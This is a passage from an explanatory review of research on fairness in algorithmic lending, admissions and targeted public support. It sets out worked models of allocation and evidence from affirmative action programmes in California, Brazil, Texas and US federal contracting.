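where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the data explain. Suppose the groups average 0 and −1, and γ is 0.5. A person with an ability of 1 can expect a score of 0.5 in the first group but 0 in the second. This happens even if the lender never sees group membership, because features such as income carry the difference. If better data raise γ to 0.8 for the second group, that person's expected score rises to 0.6. But someone in the same group with an ability of −2 goes from −1.5 to −1.8.

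She tested the idea on data from a US Census survey, predicting who would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. Among people educated beyond high school, 93% paid, compared with 89% of the rest. The basic model used only assets, debt and income. For the less educated group, she added many more variables, including food security, family structure and participation in social programmes. This reduced the average squared error for that group from 0.098 to 0.092.

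At a fixed threshold, affirmative action usually helped creditworthy people in the less educated group more than affirmative information did. But a lender that has to equalise the groups' acceptance rates among creditworthy applicants can also raise its standards for everyone else. Once Reich allowed for this, affirmative action helped the less educated group modestly, and the other group received fewer loans. Affirmative information helped the less educated group more at all but the lowest thresholds, and it had little effect on the other group.

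The gain in accuracy was small. Reich warns that data are expensive and that better information can backfire when thresholds are low, because it then pushes more people below the threshold than above it. She does not count the burden on the less educated applicants, who alone would have to tell a lender whether they had enough to eat.

Comparisons between groups can also miss inequality within them. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), which simulates repeated lending, points out that a policy can reach near-perfect parity between groups while giving most of its loans to the same wealthy people in each group.

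### Whether parity lasts

Even if two groups become identical, they may not stay that way. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models a college that admits people fairly in every generation. Each group contains "high" and "low" types. The college takes high types first, and admits the same share of each type from both groups. Anyone who attends is a high type afterwards with probability p. High types who are not admitted stay high with a lower probability, and low types who are not admitted stay low. The next generation of each group starts with the resulting mix of types.

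On average, the groups converge. If the college has places for 30% of the population and p is 0.9, both groups tend towards 27% high types, even if they start at 10% and 70%. Near parity, the model's equations imply that the expected gap shrinks by about 14% per generation, so it halves in about five generations. A more effective college makes the gap last longer, because the children of those who attended are more likely to get in themselves. If p is 0.99, halving the gap takes nearly 50 generations.

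Meanwhile, chance keeps creating new gaps. With places for only a tenth of the population and 100 people in each group, the largest gap over 100 generations averaged about 10 percentage points, when the most one group could reach was roughly 20%. With groups of 10, at some point nearly all the high types came from one group. These gaps almost vanish in large populations, so chance alone matters more for a small fellowship or promotions within a firm than for a national university system.

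In a second version of the model, success also helps a person's neighbours. People who miss out on college get an extra chance of becoming high types if their group is currently ahead, for instance because they know more people who can recommend them for jobs. Pokharel and colleagues prove that any such advantage, however small, makes the gap permanent. If the extra chance is 3 percentage points and those who miss out have no other way to be high types, solving the equations gives about 35% high types in the leading group and 20% in the other. At 15 points or more, the trailing group ends up with no high types. Simulations with a continuous range of ability gave similar results, and adding college places reduced the gap without removing it.

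The word "any" depends on the strong assumption that a group one person ahead gets the same advantage as a group far ahead. If the advantage grew in proportion to the lead, small gaps would still fade in the example above as long as the extra chance was less than about a fifth of the lead. Real networks may well give a larger advantage than that, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

Whether a temporary programme can close the gap for good depends largely on what caused it. If the groups are alike and only employers' low expectations hold one back, a temporary subsidy can work, as in the three-result example. If B's costs remain higher, parity ends when the support ends. In the hiring example with doubled stakes, returning the job's value to 1 would cut B's qualified share from 80% to 40%. Employers would then stop accepting B's unclear results, and the share would fall to 20%. The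 rules that Somerstep and colleagues design have the same weakness, because each new cohort starts with the old disadvantage and only the separate formulas offset it.

Jabbari and Wang's more optimistic long-run result also comes from a policy that never stops, since their lender keeps lending to everyone who has always repaid. If luck and networks can reopen a gap between identical groups, then even after a programme has fully succeeded, someone would need to keep measuring the gap and restart the support before a small lead became entrenched.

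## Choosing whom to invest in on a limited budget

Support costs money, so an institution usually has to choose who gets it. That makes investment an allocation problem. The institution needs an objective, such as the number of people who find work, a budget, and an estimate of how much help would change each person's outcome. It may also add a fairness constraint. If zᵢ is 1 when person i gets help and 0 otherwise, and the budget covers B people, the problem is to choose the z's that

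maximise the sum of everyone's expected outcomes, subject to z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ ≤ B

### Risk and benefit

Agencies often rank people by risk, meaning the chance of a bad outcome without help. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) describes how public employment services in many countries try to identify people likely to be out of work for more than a year, so as to help them early. But the people at highest risk are not always the ones who benefit most from help.

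Suppose an employment office has 400 places on a training course and 1,200 job seekers, half of them from each group.

| Prospects | Members of A | Members of B | Chance of a job without the course | Chance with the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 100 | 300 | 10% | 15% |
| Middling | 200 | 200 | 40% | 65% |
| Good | 300 | 100 | 85% | 90% |

The course does most for people with middling prospects. Those with poor prospects need more than it offers, and most of those with good prospects would find work anyway.

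| Who gets the 400 places | Extra jobs | Group A in work | Group B in work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 57.5% | 32.5% | 25 points |
| People with good prospects | 20 | 60% | 33.3% | 26.7 points |
| People with poor prospects | 20 | 58.3% | 35% | 23.3 points |
| People with middling prospects | 100 | 65.8% | 40.8% | 25 points |
| Members of B with middling prospects, then those with poor ones | 60 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 15 points |

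Ranking people by risk creates a fifth as many jobs as ranking them by benefit. Group B gets 300 places instead of 200, but 15 extra jobs instead of 50. Ranking by benefit leaves the gap between the groups unchanged, though. To narrow it substantially, the office has to use affirmative action when choosing whom to invest in, which means 40 fewer jobs. The people at highest risk might benefit most from a different course, so the office would have to estimate the benefit of each kind of help separately.

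Selective institutions often rank people by how well they are likely to do. Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection*, look for university admissions rules that maximise the expected performance of admitted students, minus a penalty for unequal admission rates. They find that simple rules can admit more disadvantaged students with little loss of performance. But a student who would do well at one university might have done just as well elsewhere, so these rules don't necessarily select the students who would gain most from a place.

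Benefit is harder to estimate than risk because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help. To estimate benefit, an institution needs an experiment or assumptions about cause and effect. But it may not need a precise estimate for everyone. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Casacuberta and Hardt that finding a good allocation can take less data than estimating how the effect of help varies between people.

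### Limiting the benefit of privilege

If members of a privileged group gain more from the same help, a plan that maximises total benefit will favour them. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, illustrate this with a subsidy for moving to a neighbourhood with good transport. Moving adds $100,000 to a person's income over ten years, plus another $50,000 for members of the majority group, because employers and others discriminate against the minority. If there is money for only one subsidy, total income is highest when a member of the majority gets it.

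Spillovers can make this worse. Suppose everyone who stays behind loses $10,000 for each majority-group member who moves away, because the old neighbourhood declines. With one person from each group, subsidising the majority member still adds more in total, $140,000 against $100,000, but it leaves the minority member worse off than with no programme.

Kusner and colleagues' method starts with a causal model, a set of equations that predict each person's outcome from their characteristics, their group, the help they get and the help their neighbours get. For any proposed plan, the model makes two predictions about each person. One is their expected outcome as they are, and the other is what it would be if they belonged to a different group. The difference is the part of the outcome that they owe to their group. An algorithm then searches for the plan with the highest total outcome in which,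 for every person,

expected outcome − expected outcome in a different group < limit

In the first version of the housing example, a majority-group member who gets the subsidy is $50,000 better off because of their group. A $40,000 limit on this advantage rules out giving them the subsidy, so it goes to the minority member, while a $60,000 limit lets the majority member receive it. Kusner and colleagues suggest trying a range of limits to see how much each one reduces the total benefit.

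The limit applies to the whole outcome, including any advantage that existed before the programme. If being in the majority adds a fixed amount to a person's outcome that the help cannot change, a tight limit rules out every plan, even doing nothing. As Kusner and colleagues point out, no algorithm can solve that problem, and the institution needs to offer a different kind of help.

One test of the method used data from 345 New York City high schools. In this exercise, the US Department of Education can pay for calculus teachers at 25 schools and wants as many students as possible to take a college entrance exam. Students can often take classes at neighbouring schools, so a new class also helps the schools around it, especially the closest ones. The size of the effect depends on whether most of a school's students are black, Hispanic or white.

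Without a limit on privilege, all 25 classes went to majority-white schools. When the researchers limited privilege to 4.6 percentage points of exam-taking, the classes went to majority-Hispanic and majority-black schools, some in poorer areas such as the North Bronx. When they loosened the limit to 8.4 points, more majority-white schools and fewer majority-black ones got a class.

The exercise shows how strongly the constraint can change an allocation, but it is weak evidence about the effect of calculus classes. No school got a teacher, and the researchers fitted the model to existing differences between schools. If the majority-white schools that teach calculus also have richer parents, the estimated effect of the classes may include some of the effect of parents' money. That could explain part of the all-white allocation.

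### Making the gap the objective

To apply the limit, Kusner and colleagues have to predict what would happen at a school if most of its students were of another race. Some scholars doubt that this question has a clear answer. Nobody can change a person's race and hold everything else fixed, and a family's economic history may be part of what race means in a society rather than something race causes.

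Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, use race or gender only to divide people into groups. They estimate how each possible intervention would change each group's outcomes, then choose the one that leaves the smallest gap between groups. Their example is an employer that can afford one booth at a university career fair. Of the students of one gender, 7.9% apply for its jobs, compared with 16% of the other. A booth at the first university would raise these rates to 15.7% and 24%, leaving the gap at about 8 points. A booth at the second would reduce the gap to 6 points, so the employer chooses the second.

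A plan could minimise the gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off. Bynum and colleagues therefore suggest a "do no harm" constraint, under which no group's expected outcome may fall. An institution could also look for the cheapest plan that brings every group above a minimum level.

Bynum and colleagues repeated the calculus exercise with newer data on 490 New York schools. They estimated exam-taking separately for seven racial categories within each school, whereas Kusner and colleagues had labelled each school by its largest racial group. The change matters because a majority-white school may have many black students, who would benefit from a new class there. Bynum and colleagues report that their approach can pick a completely different set of schools.

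### When in life to invest

Much of the gap between groups may already exist by the time people apply for a job or a training course. *Pipeline Interventions* (Arunachaleswaran, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) models life as a series of stages, such as preschool, school, college and work. At each stage, a person has some chance of moving to each of a few positions in the next stage. A planner can pay to change these chances but must split one budget between the stages.

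Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B go to a good school. Students from good schools have a 70% chance of getting a good job, and students from weak schools have a 30% chance.

| What the planner pays for | Group A in good jobs | Group B in good jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 38% |
| 20 points more chance of a good school for B | 62% | 46% |
| 20 points more chance of a good job for students from weak schools | 66% | 54% |

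The early option moves a fifth of B to schools where the chance of a good job is 40 points higher, a gain of 8 points for the group. The late option raises that chance by 20 points for four-fifths of B, a gain of 16. Early spending is therefore better for B only if the late option costs more than twice as much. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that later interventions are often more expensive, and their method can account for this. But early spending is not necessarily the best way to close a gap that starts early.

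In the model, a person's prospects depend only on their current position, so a rich child and a poor child at the same school have the same prospects from then on. This probably overstates what a good school can do.

The best plan also depends on whether the planner cares about the average outcome or about the group with the worst prospects. Suppose there are four starting groups, one with 97% of the population and three with 1% each. Without investment, nobody gets a good job, and the budget is just enough to guarantee good jobs for one group. Spending it all on the largest group puts 97% of people in good jobs. To make the worst-off group's chances as high as possible, the planner would instead divide the budget equally among the groups, which gives everyone a 25% chance of a good job.

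Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that the average can fall by a factor close to the number of starting groups, and that this loss disappears once the budget is large enough to improve every group's chances. The example is extreme because changing the chances of 1% of the population costs as much as changing those of 97%. If the cost depended on the number of people helped, the planner could give every group a 97% chance without lowering the average.

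*Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (Heidari and Kleinberg, 2021) extends the question across generations. It models a society with a limited number of opportunities, such as university places, and two classes, advantaged and disadvantaged. Ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both classes. Suppose there are places for 20% of each generation, and a person of ability a succeeds with probability 0.6a if disadvantaged and 0.6a + 0.2 if advantaged. A disadvantaged person who succeeds moves their family into the advantaged class.

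The society aims only to maximize the total number of successes, with later generations counting for less. If it ignored the future, it would accept everyone whose predicted chance of success was above a single threshold. But when a disadvantaged person succeeds, their child also starts with better prospects, which improves the next generation's results. The society therefore does better by accepting a disadvantaged applicant over an advantaged one with a slightly better chance of success. This is affirmative action by class, even though the society places no value on equality.

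This preference may be temporary. Heidari and Kleinberg prove that it stops once the disadvantaged share of the population falls to

1 − (ks/2h) × (1 + √(1 + 2hγ/(1 − γ)))

or to zero if this is negative. (The formula also has an upper cap, which doesn't matter here.) In the example, k is the share who get a place (0.2), s is the weight on ability (0.6) and h is the head start of the advantaged (0.2). The discount factor, γ, is how much each generation counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.5, the preference stops when about 35% of people are disadvantaged. If it is 0.9, the figure is 6%, and above about 0.92 the preference continues until hardly anyone is disadvantaged.

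After that point, both classes face the same threshold, but the disadvantaged get no places. With a γ of 0.5, the common threshold is a 62% chance of success, while even the most able disadvantaged person has only a 60% chance. More than a third of the population then stays disadvantaged, because the society already has enough well-prepared applicants to fill its places. Unless it gave great weight to the future, a society would need a reason beyond total performance to end the disadvantage.

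Heidari and Kleinberg also assume that the society can measure ability perfectly. They leave out discrimination by race or gender, so their result supports preferences based on class but does not directly address those based on race or gender.

### A simulation of help for job seekers

Austria's public employment service, AMS, reasoned much like the office in the training example. It introduced a system that predicts each job seeker's chance of finding work and sorts people into low, moderate and high prospects. AMS intended to concentrate support on the moderate group, because a little help could lift their prospects to an acceptable level, whereas people with low prospects would need much more. The model had learned from past employment records, and gender and caring responsibilities were among its most influential inputs. This led to a broad public debate about whether the system would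 entrench the discrimination in those records.

In *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*, Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2023) simulated a simplified agency of this kind. Each job seeker has two skills. The first is equally common in both groups, but members of the worse-off group tend to have less of the second. Employers see both skills, while the agency sees only the first skill and the person's group. The agency sorts people into low and high prospects using records of how long earlier job seekers took to find work. People with high prospects get a short course and return to the job market at once. Those with low prospects get longer training, which improves their skills more but keeps them out of the market for five rounds.

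The researchers compared an agency that used group membership in its predictions with one that didn't. They tried four policies: equally effective help for everyone, help only for people classed as having low prospects, help only for those classed as having high prospects, and help for everyone that was half as effective for people wrongly classed as having low prospects.

When the agency ignored group membership, the skills gap hardly changed under most policies, because the one skill the agency could see was equally common in both groups and it gave both much the same help. When it used group membership, it sent more of the worse-off group to the longer training, and the gap narrowed under all four policies but never closed. It narrowed least when only people with high prospects got help.

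Using group membership also led to unfair decisions about individuals. In a labour market without bias, 10–20% of the people whom the agency classed as having low prospects had high ones, and would have been classed correctly if they had belonged to the other group. When employers favoured the better-off group, the share roughly doubled. People misclassified in this way spend five rounds out of the job market, though under most of the policies they also get extra training. In a system like Austria's, which gives priority to people with moderate prospects, someone wrongly classed as having low prospects could get less help.

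Scher and colleagues measured the gap only among people still looking for work, which can be misleading. When employers were biased and the agency ignored group membership, helping only people with high prospects narrowed the gap. This was probably because skilled members of the better-off group found jobs quickly and were no longer counted, which lowered the average skills of the group's remaining job seekers. The simulation also used artificial data and assumed there were enough jobs. In a real labour market, some of the people the agency helps would get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants.

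### Better predictions or more places

An agency with extra money could improve its predictions or help more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two for an agency that wants to find the people with the worst outcomes and can interview only part of the population. They define a prediction-access ratio:

gain from slightly more capacity ÷ gain from slightly better prediction

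The agency should expand capacity if the ratio exceeds the cost of extra capacity divided by the cost of better prediction.

Suppose the agency is looking for the worst-off 20% of people, can interview 20%, and has a model that explains 25% of the variation in outcomes. If outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, as in the paper's theory, interviewing another 1% of the population finds about 1.6% more of the worst-off, while explaining another 1% of the variation finds about 0.6% more. Interviewing more people is therefore the better buy unless that extra 1% costs more than 2.7 times as much as the improvement to the model.

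Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that the ratio is at least 1 under a wide range of conditions. This holds, for example, when the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation, the people the agency is looking for make up between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency can interview no more people than it is looking for. Better prediction matters most when the existing model is almost useless or nearly perfect.

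They then tested the theory on German records covering about 275,000 job seekers. Around 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. A complex model explained only 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind.

| Share of job seekers interviewed | Share of the long-term unemployed found | Share found by choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
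| 10% | 28% | 10% |
| 25% | 56% | 25% |
| About 40% | 75% | About 40% |

The model was much better than chance, but to find three-quarters of the people at risk, the agency would have to interview well over twice as many people as there were to find. A decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper did only 1–8% worse. An agency could use the tree and spend what it saved on more interviews.

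This measure counts the people an agency finds, whether or not it can help them. In the training example, the office could find all 400 people with poor prospects and still create only 20 jobs. The comparison also assumes that interviewing someone who is not at risk does no harm, which is reasonable for an offer of advice but less so for compulsory training.

An agency may not always need individual predictions. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, compare helping the individuals with the lowest predicted welfare with helping whole schools, hospitals or neighbourhoods. Suppose there are 100 schools of equal size and enough money to help everyone in ten of them. Half of all students don't need help, but the share who don't ranges from 10% in the neediest school to 90% in the least needy. If the agency helps everyone in the ten neediest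 schools, it spends 14% of its budget on students who don't need help. Even a perfect prediction system is therefore not worth buying if it costs more than that. If the share ranged only from 40% to 60%, the agency would spend 41% of its budget on such students, and a more expensive system could be worth buying.

A larger budget also strengthens the case for individual prediction, because the agency starts to reach schools where fewer students need help. Shirali and colleagues conclude that predicting individual need works better than helping whole schools only when inequality between schools is low and the budget is high. Their basic model assumes that everyone who needs help gains the same amount from it, but they get similar results when the gains vary within limits. However, they aim to maximize total welfare, and a plan that helps whole schools can miss poor students who attend rich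 schools.

The evidence from practice is mixed. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues cite research on Wisconsin schools in which a dropout-warning system could deliver much of its value without predicting individual students' risk. They also cite a study of eviction prevention in which targeting individuals worked much better than targeting neighbourhoods. Privacy rules may limit the data available for either approach. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends Shirali and colleagues' model to study how these limits affect the comparison between them.

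Collecting more data can also delay help. Shirali and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, show that a planner who waits may predict each person's outcome more accurately but get worse at ranking people by need, and so do less good. Inequality drives this effect. In their model of a single round of help, acting early with less accurate predictions can be better when inequality is high or the budget is large.

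In a 2026 paper, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues replace general rules with a method that agencies can apply to their own records. It calculates how much good a programme would do at different levels of capacity, data collection and generosity. If the last euro spent on interviews does more good than the last euro spent on data, the agency should move money from data to interviews until the last euro does as much good in either use. They applied the method to German employment services and to cash transfers for poor households in Ethiopia, and concluded that the best investment depends on a programme's current set-up, data and constraints in ways that no general theory can fully predict.

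## Evidence from real affirmative action and investment programmes

An institution can use theory to compare ways to use its budget, but it needs evidence from real programmes to estimate the size of each effect. Most of the good evidence comes from university admissions and hiring, where people or simple written rules did the selecting, and very little comes from machine-learning systems. This evidence still helps test the models' assumptions about whether accepting people makes them more qualified and whether giving them preference weakens their incentive to try.

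### California before and after its ban

The University of California favoured Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants until the 1998 intake, when a ballot measure, Proposition 209, ended the preference. Before then, its most selective campus, Berkeley, used something close to the separate thresholds in the lending models. It combined school grades and test scores into an index of up to 8,000 points. In one year it guaranteed a place to applicants from those three groups with more than 6,500 points and to everyone else with more than 7,150. Staff read many of the applications below those marks.

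Bleemer (2021), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, matched all Californians who applied to the University of California as freshmen between 1994 and 2002 to state wage records, whichever college they attended. He compared how outcomes changed after Proposition 209 for minority applicants and for white and Asian applicants, adjusting for their schools, grades and test scores.

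| Outcome for minority applicants | Change after the ban |
|---|---|
| Enrolled at one of the three most selective campuses | −7.6 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree within six years | −0.7 points (95% interval −1.7 to +0.3) |
| The same, lowest quarter by index | −4.3 points |
| Earned a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) | −1.0 point |
| Earned a graduate degree | −1.3 points |
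| Average yearly wages between ages 24 and 34 | −5% |

Bleemer said in a radio interview carried by WSHU (2023) that Black and Hispanic enrolment at Berkeley and UCLA fell by about 40% within a year. Many of the students who missed out went to less selective campuses and took places that had previously gone to minority applicants with lower scores, who in turn went to even less selective campuses.

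In Liu and colleagues' lending model, people with lower scores gain less from acceptance, and below some score it harms them. But in California, the lowest-scoring quarter of minority applicants had the largest drop in degrees and the largest percentage drop in wages when the preference ended. If the university had an outcome curve like the lender's, it seems to have been admitting minority applicants at a rate below the curve's peak.

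The evidence that the ban lowered minority applicants' wages is stronger than the evidence for how much it lowered them. The ban kept about 8 in every 100 minority applicants out of the top campuses, and the average wage of all minority applicants fell by 5%. If those 8 had borne the whole loss, their wages would have had to fall by nearly two-thirds. Other minority applicants also went to less selective campuses, which spreads the loss over more people. But minority applicants' wages were already falling relative to other applicants' before the ban. When Bleemer ranked applicants' wages against those of slightly older graduates of the same ethnicity, the earlier trend disappeared and a drop of about one percentile remained, or roughly $1,900 a year.

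The wage loss also came from Hispanic applicants. Black applicants' shift to worse colleges was at least as large, yet their wages did not clearly fall. There were far fewer Black applicants, so the estimate for them is imprecise, but it is a reason not to assume that a better college place always leads to better pay.

The preference would have been a poor use of places if the people it kept out would have gained more from them. To check, Bleemer compared white and Asian applicants to Berkeley in 1996 and 1997 whose index was just above or just below the mark for guaranteed admission. Those just above it got in almost automatically, compared with about half of those just below. Both groups ended up with similar degrees and wages, because those Berkeley rejected went to other good universities. The estimates don't rule out some benefit from admission, but they suggest that the preference gave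 places to people who gained more from them, as an institution that ranked applicants by benefit would want.

The US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling extended California's ban on race-conscious admissions to the whole country, and the first changes in enrolment varied between universities. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that Black students made up 5% of its first-year class in 2024, down from about 13% in recent years. At Yale the share stayed at 14%. The effect on wages won't be clear until the 2030s.

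### Quotas at a Brazilian university

Rio de Janeiro's state university, UERJ, went much further than California. From 2004 it reserved 45% of the places on every course for applicants from low-income families, mostly those who were Black or had attended public schools. The last person to get a reserved place typically scored 1.5 standard deviations below the last person to get an ordinary one.

Machado, Reyes and Riehl (2023), in *The direct and spillover effects of large-scale affirmative action*, matched applicants to the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ) from 1995 to 2011 with Brazil's national employment records. On the 24 courses where the reserved places usually filled up, they compared applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off for a reserved place. For those who just got in, attending UERJ raised hourly pay by 14% six to nine years after they applied, but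 by only about 2% after 10 to 13 years.

UERJ students with reserved places were 14 percentage points more likely to join a firm that employed other graduates of their course, and such firms paid considerably more. Machado and colleagues calculate that this explains nearly half of the early pay gain. The gain did not come from extra degrees, since just over 70% of the applicants who narrowly missed a reserved place earned a degree somewhere anyway, and a reserved place did not change the chance of earning one.

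In the lending models, a borrower whose score rises has become more likely to repay and stays that way unless something else happens. The UERJ gain looks more like the advantage of a good first job, which fades over a career. A person can benefit a great deal from such a job without becoming much more qualified, in which case the group's base rate hardly changes.

The results in the second half of the study are more troubling. Some courses, such as law and medicine, filled their reserved places, while others, such as mathematics and teacher training, attracted too few eligible applicants and gave the spare places to other applicants. Machado and colleagues used this difference to see how the policy affected "top enrollees", students whose exam scores would have got them in with or without quotas. These students make up roughly the top half of each class.

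| Group | Comparison | Hourly pay after 6–9 years | After 10–13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with reserved places | Just above and just below the cut-off | +14% | +2% |
| Students with ordinary places, after quotas began | Just above and just below the cut-off | −8% | Smaller loss |
| Top enrollees | Courses with more and fewer quota students, before and after 2004 | −14% | Similar loss |

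The last row shows the effect of being in a class where the share of quota students rose by 19 percentage points more than elsewhere. Black and indigenous students among the top enrollees also lost out, though they numbered only about 1,600 and the estimate is rough. Machado and colleagues conclude that these students might have been better off under a smaller quota.

Part of the loss seems to come from weaker teaching or weaker classmates. On a national exam for final-year students, the share of questions answered correctly by white UERJ students from private schools, who could not use the quotas, fell by 2.2 percentage points relative to similar universities without quotas. Another part comes from top enrollees becoming less likely to work at the well-paying firms that had hired UERJ graduates before 2004. This fits Kannan and colleagues' model, in which employers take admissions rules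 into account, except that at UERJ even the strongest students admitted without any preference lost out.

Machado and colleagues attribute about a third of the pay loss to learning, 10–17% to networks, and a quarter to slight differences in who enrolled, which aren't a spillover. Nearly a third remains unexplained. The comparison also assumes that pay for students on the two kinds of course would otherwise have moved together through a severe recession. The researchers make this more plausible by comparing courses within the same broad field and showing that pay in the relevant industries followed similar paths, but the 14% figure is still less certain than the gain at the cut-off.

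If it is right, a policy that helps the people it selects can still lower total earnings. In a class of 100, 19 extra quota students who each earned $110 a month more would gain about $2,100 a month between them, while 50 top enrollees who each earned $170 less would lose $8,500. This calculation is crude, because it assumes that every quota student gains as much as the one at the cut-off and leaves out the applicants whom the quota displaced. It also ignores that a dollar means more to a student from a poor family.

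Few of the models allow for the effect that selecting one person has on others. In Liu and colleagues' model, a loan to one person does not affect anyone else's chance of repaying. That is probably a fair assumption for a bank, because its customers don't study together or recommend each other for jobs, but it is a poor one for universities and perhaps for employers.

### The mismatch dispute

Critics of affirmative action often argue that it harms the people it selects. They claim that students who enter a selective college with weaker preparation will struggle there, and would learn more at a less selective college among students of similar ability. This argument dates back to the economist Thomas Sowell in the 1970s. If such "mismatch" is common, Proposition 209 should have helped minority students.

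Some evidence suggests that banning affirmative action helped minority students graduate. Arcidiacono and colleagues (2014), in *Affirmative action and university fit*, found that minority graduation rates within the University of California rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban. They argue that some campuses are better at graduating well-prepared students and others at graduating less-prepared ones, and that the ban sorted students between them more efficiently. In their preferred estimate, better sorting accounts for 18% of the increase, or about 0.8 points, which is a modest share even though this study is the most favourable to mismatch.

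A university system's graduation rate can also rise after a ban on affirmative action even though fewer minority students graduate overall. Suppose the system enrols 800 minority students, 600 of them well prepared with an 80% chance of graduating and 200 less prepared with a 60% chance. Their graduation rate is 75%. If a ban sends the 200 to colleges outside the system, where their chance is 50%, the system's rate for minority students rises to 80%, while the rate for all 800 falls to 72.5%.

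Arcidiacono and colleagues adjusted for students' preparation, but their data recorded grades and test scores only in broad bands. Bleemer reports that the apparent benefit of the ban disappears when he replaces the bands with exact scores. When he follows applicants to whatever college they attended, he finds that the ban harmed them, and that the weakest-prepared lost the most.

Bleemer found that the ban on affirmative action didn't improve minority students' grades or persistence in science at the University of California, and fewer of them finished with a science degree. Mismatch seems most plausible in science, because each course builds on the last and a student who falls behind has trouble catching up. Minority students did earn lower grades in introductory science courses and drop out of them more often, but their preparation before college explained most of this gap, whichever campus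 they attended.

The Brazilian results are more mixed. Students who only just got a reserved place had much lower entrance scores than those who only just got an ordinary place, but 64% of them graduated from their course within nine years, compared with about 70% of the others. But on science and engineering courses, quota students graduated at much lower rates, and Machado and colleagues found no sign that getting in raised their pay. This is a reason to doubt the benefit of quotas on those courses, but it doesn't show the harm that the mismatch hypothesis predicts, because the students did no worse than applicants who narrowly missed out.

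On balance, the evidence is against the claim that mismatch generally harms the students whom selective universities favour in admissions, though it may well harm some students on some courses. Anyone applying Mouzannar and colleagues' model to a university would have to measure the effect of acceptance course by course.

### Effort before selection

Coate and Loury's model raises a different worry, that a preference will lead people to put in less effort before selection. To test this, researchers have to study schoolchildren rather than university students.

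In 2003 a Supreme Court ruling allowed public universities in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi to resume considering race in admissions after several years. In *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024) used national SAT data to study how the change affected white and minority students separately, and Texas school records to compare the two groups. In Texas, the gaps between them in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed. White students in the three states also benefited.

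The improvement among minority students came mainly from the top half of the test score distribution. Akhtari and colleagues explain that the benefit of studying rose most for these students. A preference at a selective university can put a place within reach of a good student who had given up on one, but it means little to someone with no prospect of getting in. This matches the favourable case in Coate and Loury's model, where relaxing a very strict standard gives people more reason to qualify.

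Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, ran a field experiment that measured effort directly, by tracking how much students practised on a website before a mathematics exam. They paid the students according to how well they did on the exam relative to others. When disadvantaged students were given a preference, most of them practised more and scored higher, and the group's average rose, but the most able of them did worse.

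That last result is a small example of the discouraging effect. A student who would probably have won a prize anyway can ease off once the rule favours her. This need not conflict with the gains in the top half of the distribution in Texas, because the top half is a much broader group, and many of its members would have been near the margin for a selective university.

California offers some evidence of what happens when affirmative action ends. After the ban, the number of Black and Hispanic applicants to the university fell by 12–13%, or more than 1,100 a year. Bleemer estimates that almost 80% of the missing applicants would have got into at least one campus. People who expected rejection stopped applying, even though filling in a form is a far smaller investment than years of study.

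None of this supports the patronising equilibrium, in which a group ends up less qualified because its members can succeed without effort. In both studies of effort, the favoured group did better on average. But neither study reproduces the conditions under which Coate and Loury predict this outcome. In their model, employers have to reach a fixed acceptance rate, even if that means accepting people who failed the test. The universities in Texas had no such target, and the students in the experiment still had to outscore others to earn more.

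UERJ's quota comes closer, and its design shows how an institution can avoid this problem. Applicants had to pass a qualifying exam to compete for reserved places, which went to the highest scorers. When too few eligible people applied, the university gave the remaining places to other applicants instead of lowering its standards to fill them. A regulator that required equal acceptance rates regardless of applicants' results would remove both safeguards, and no field study here covers that case.

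### After the policy ends

A temporary preference makes most sense if its effects last after it ends. The best evidence that they do comes from Executive Order 11246. From 1965, it required large federal contractors to compare their workforce with the qualified local population and make a "good faith" effort to close any shortfall of minority workers. The requirement applied only while a firm had a contract, so it started and ended for reasons that had little to do with whom the firm employed.

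*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) studied US workplaces between 1978 and 2004. It compared a main sample of 36,030 workplaces whose firms gained and later lost contractor status with workplaces whose firms never had a contract. Before the first contract, the Black share of employees followed the same trend in both groups. In the five years after it, the share rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, from a starting point of about 14%. In the five years after the last contract ended, it rose by another 0.8 points. The effect was still visible more than a decade later.

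Miller finds little sign that employers kept going because they hoped for another contract. Workplaces that later won a contract again showed no more persistence than those that didn't, and a higher Black share didn't make a firm more likely to become a contractor.

Coate and Loury's explanation for lasting gains doesn't fit either, since one firm's contract barely changes workers' incentive to train. Miller argues instead that the rule led employers to get better at judging applicants, for example by training recruitment staff, developing job tests or building links with schools. Once a firm has paid for these things, it has good reason to keep using them. Better screening of this kind resembles Reich's affirmative information more than a lower threshold. But Miller cannot rule out other explanations, such as managers changing their beliefs about Black workers, or Black applicants preferring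 workplaces with Black colleagues.

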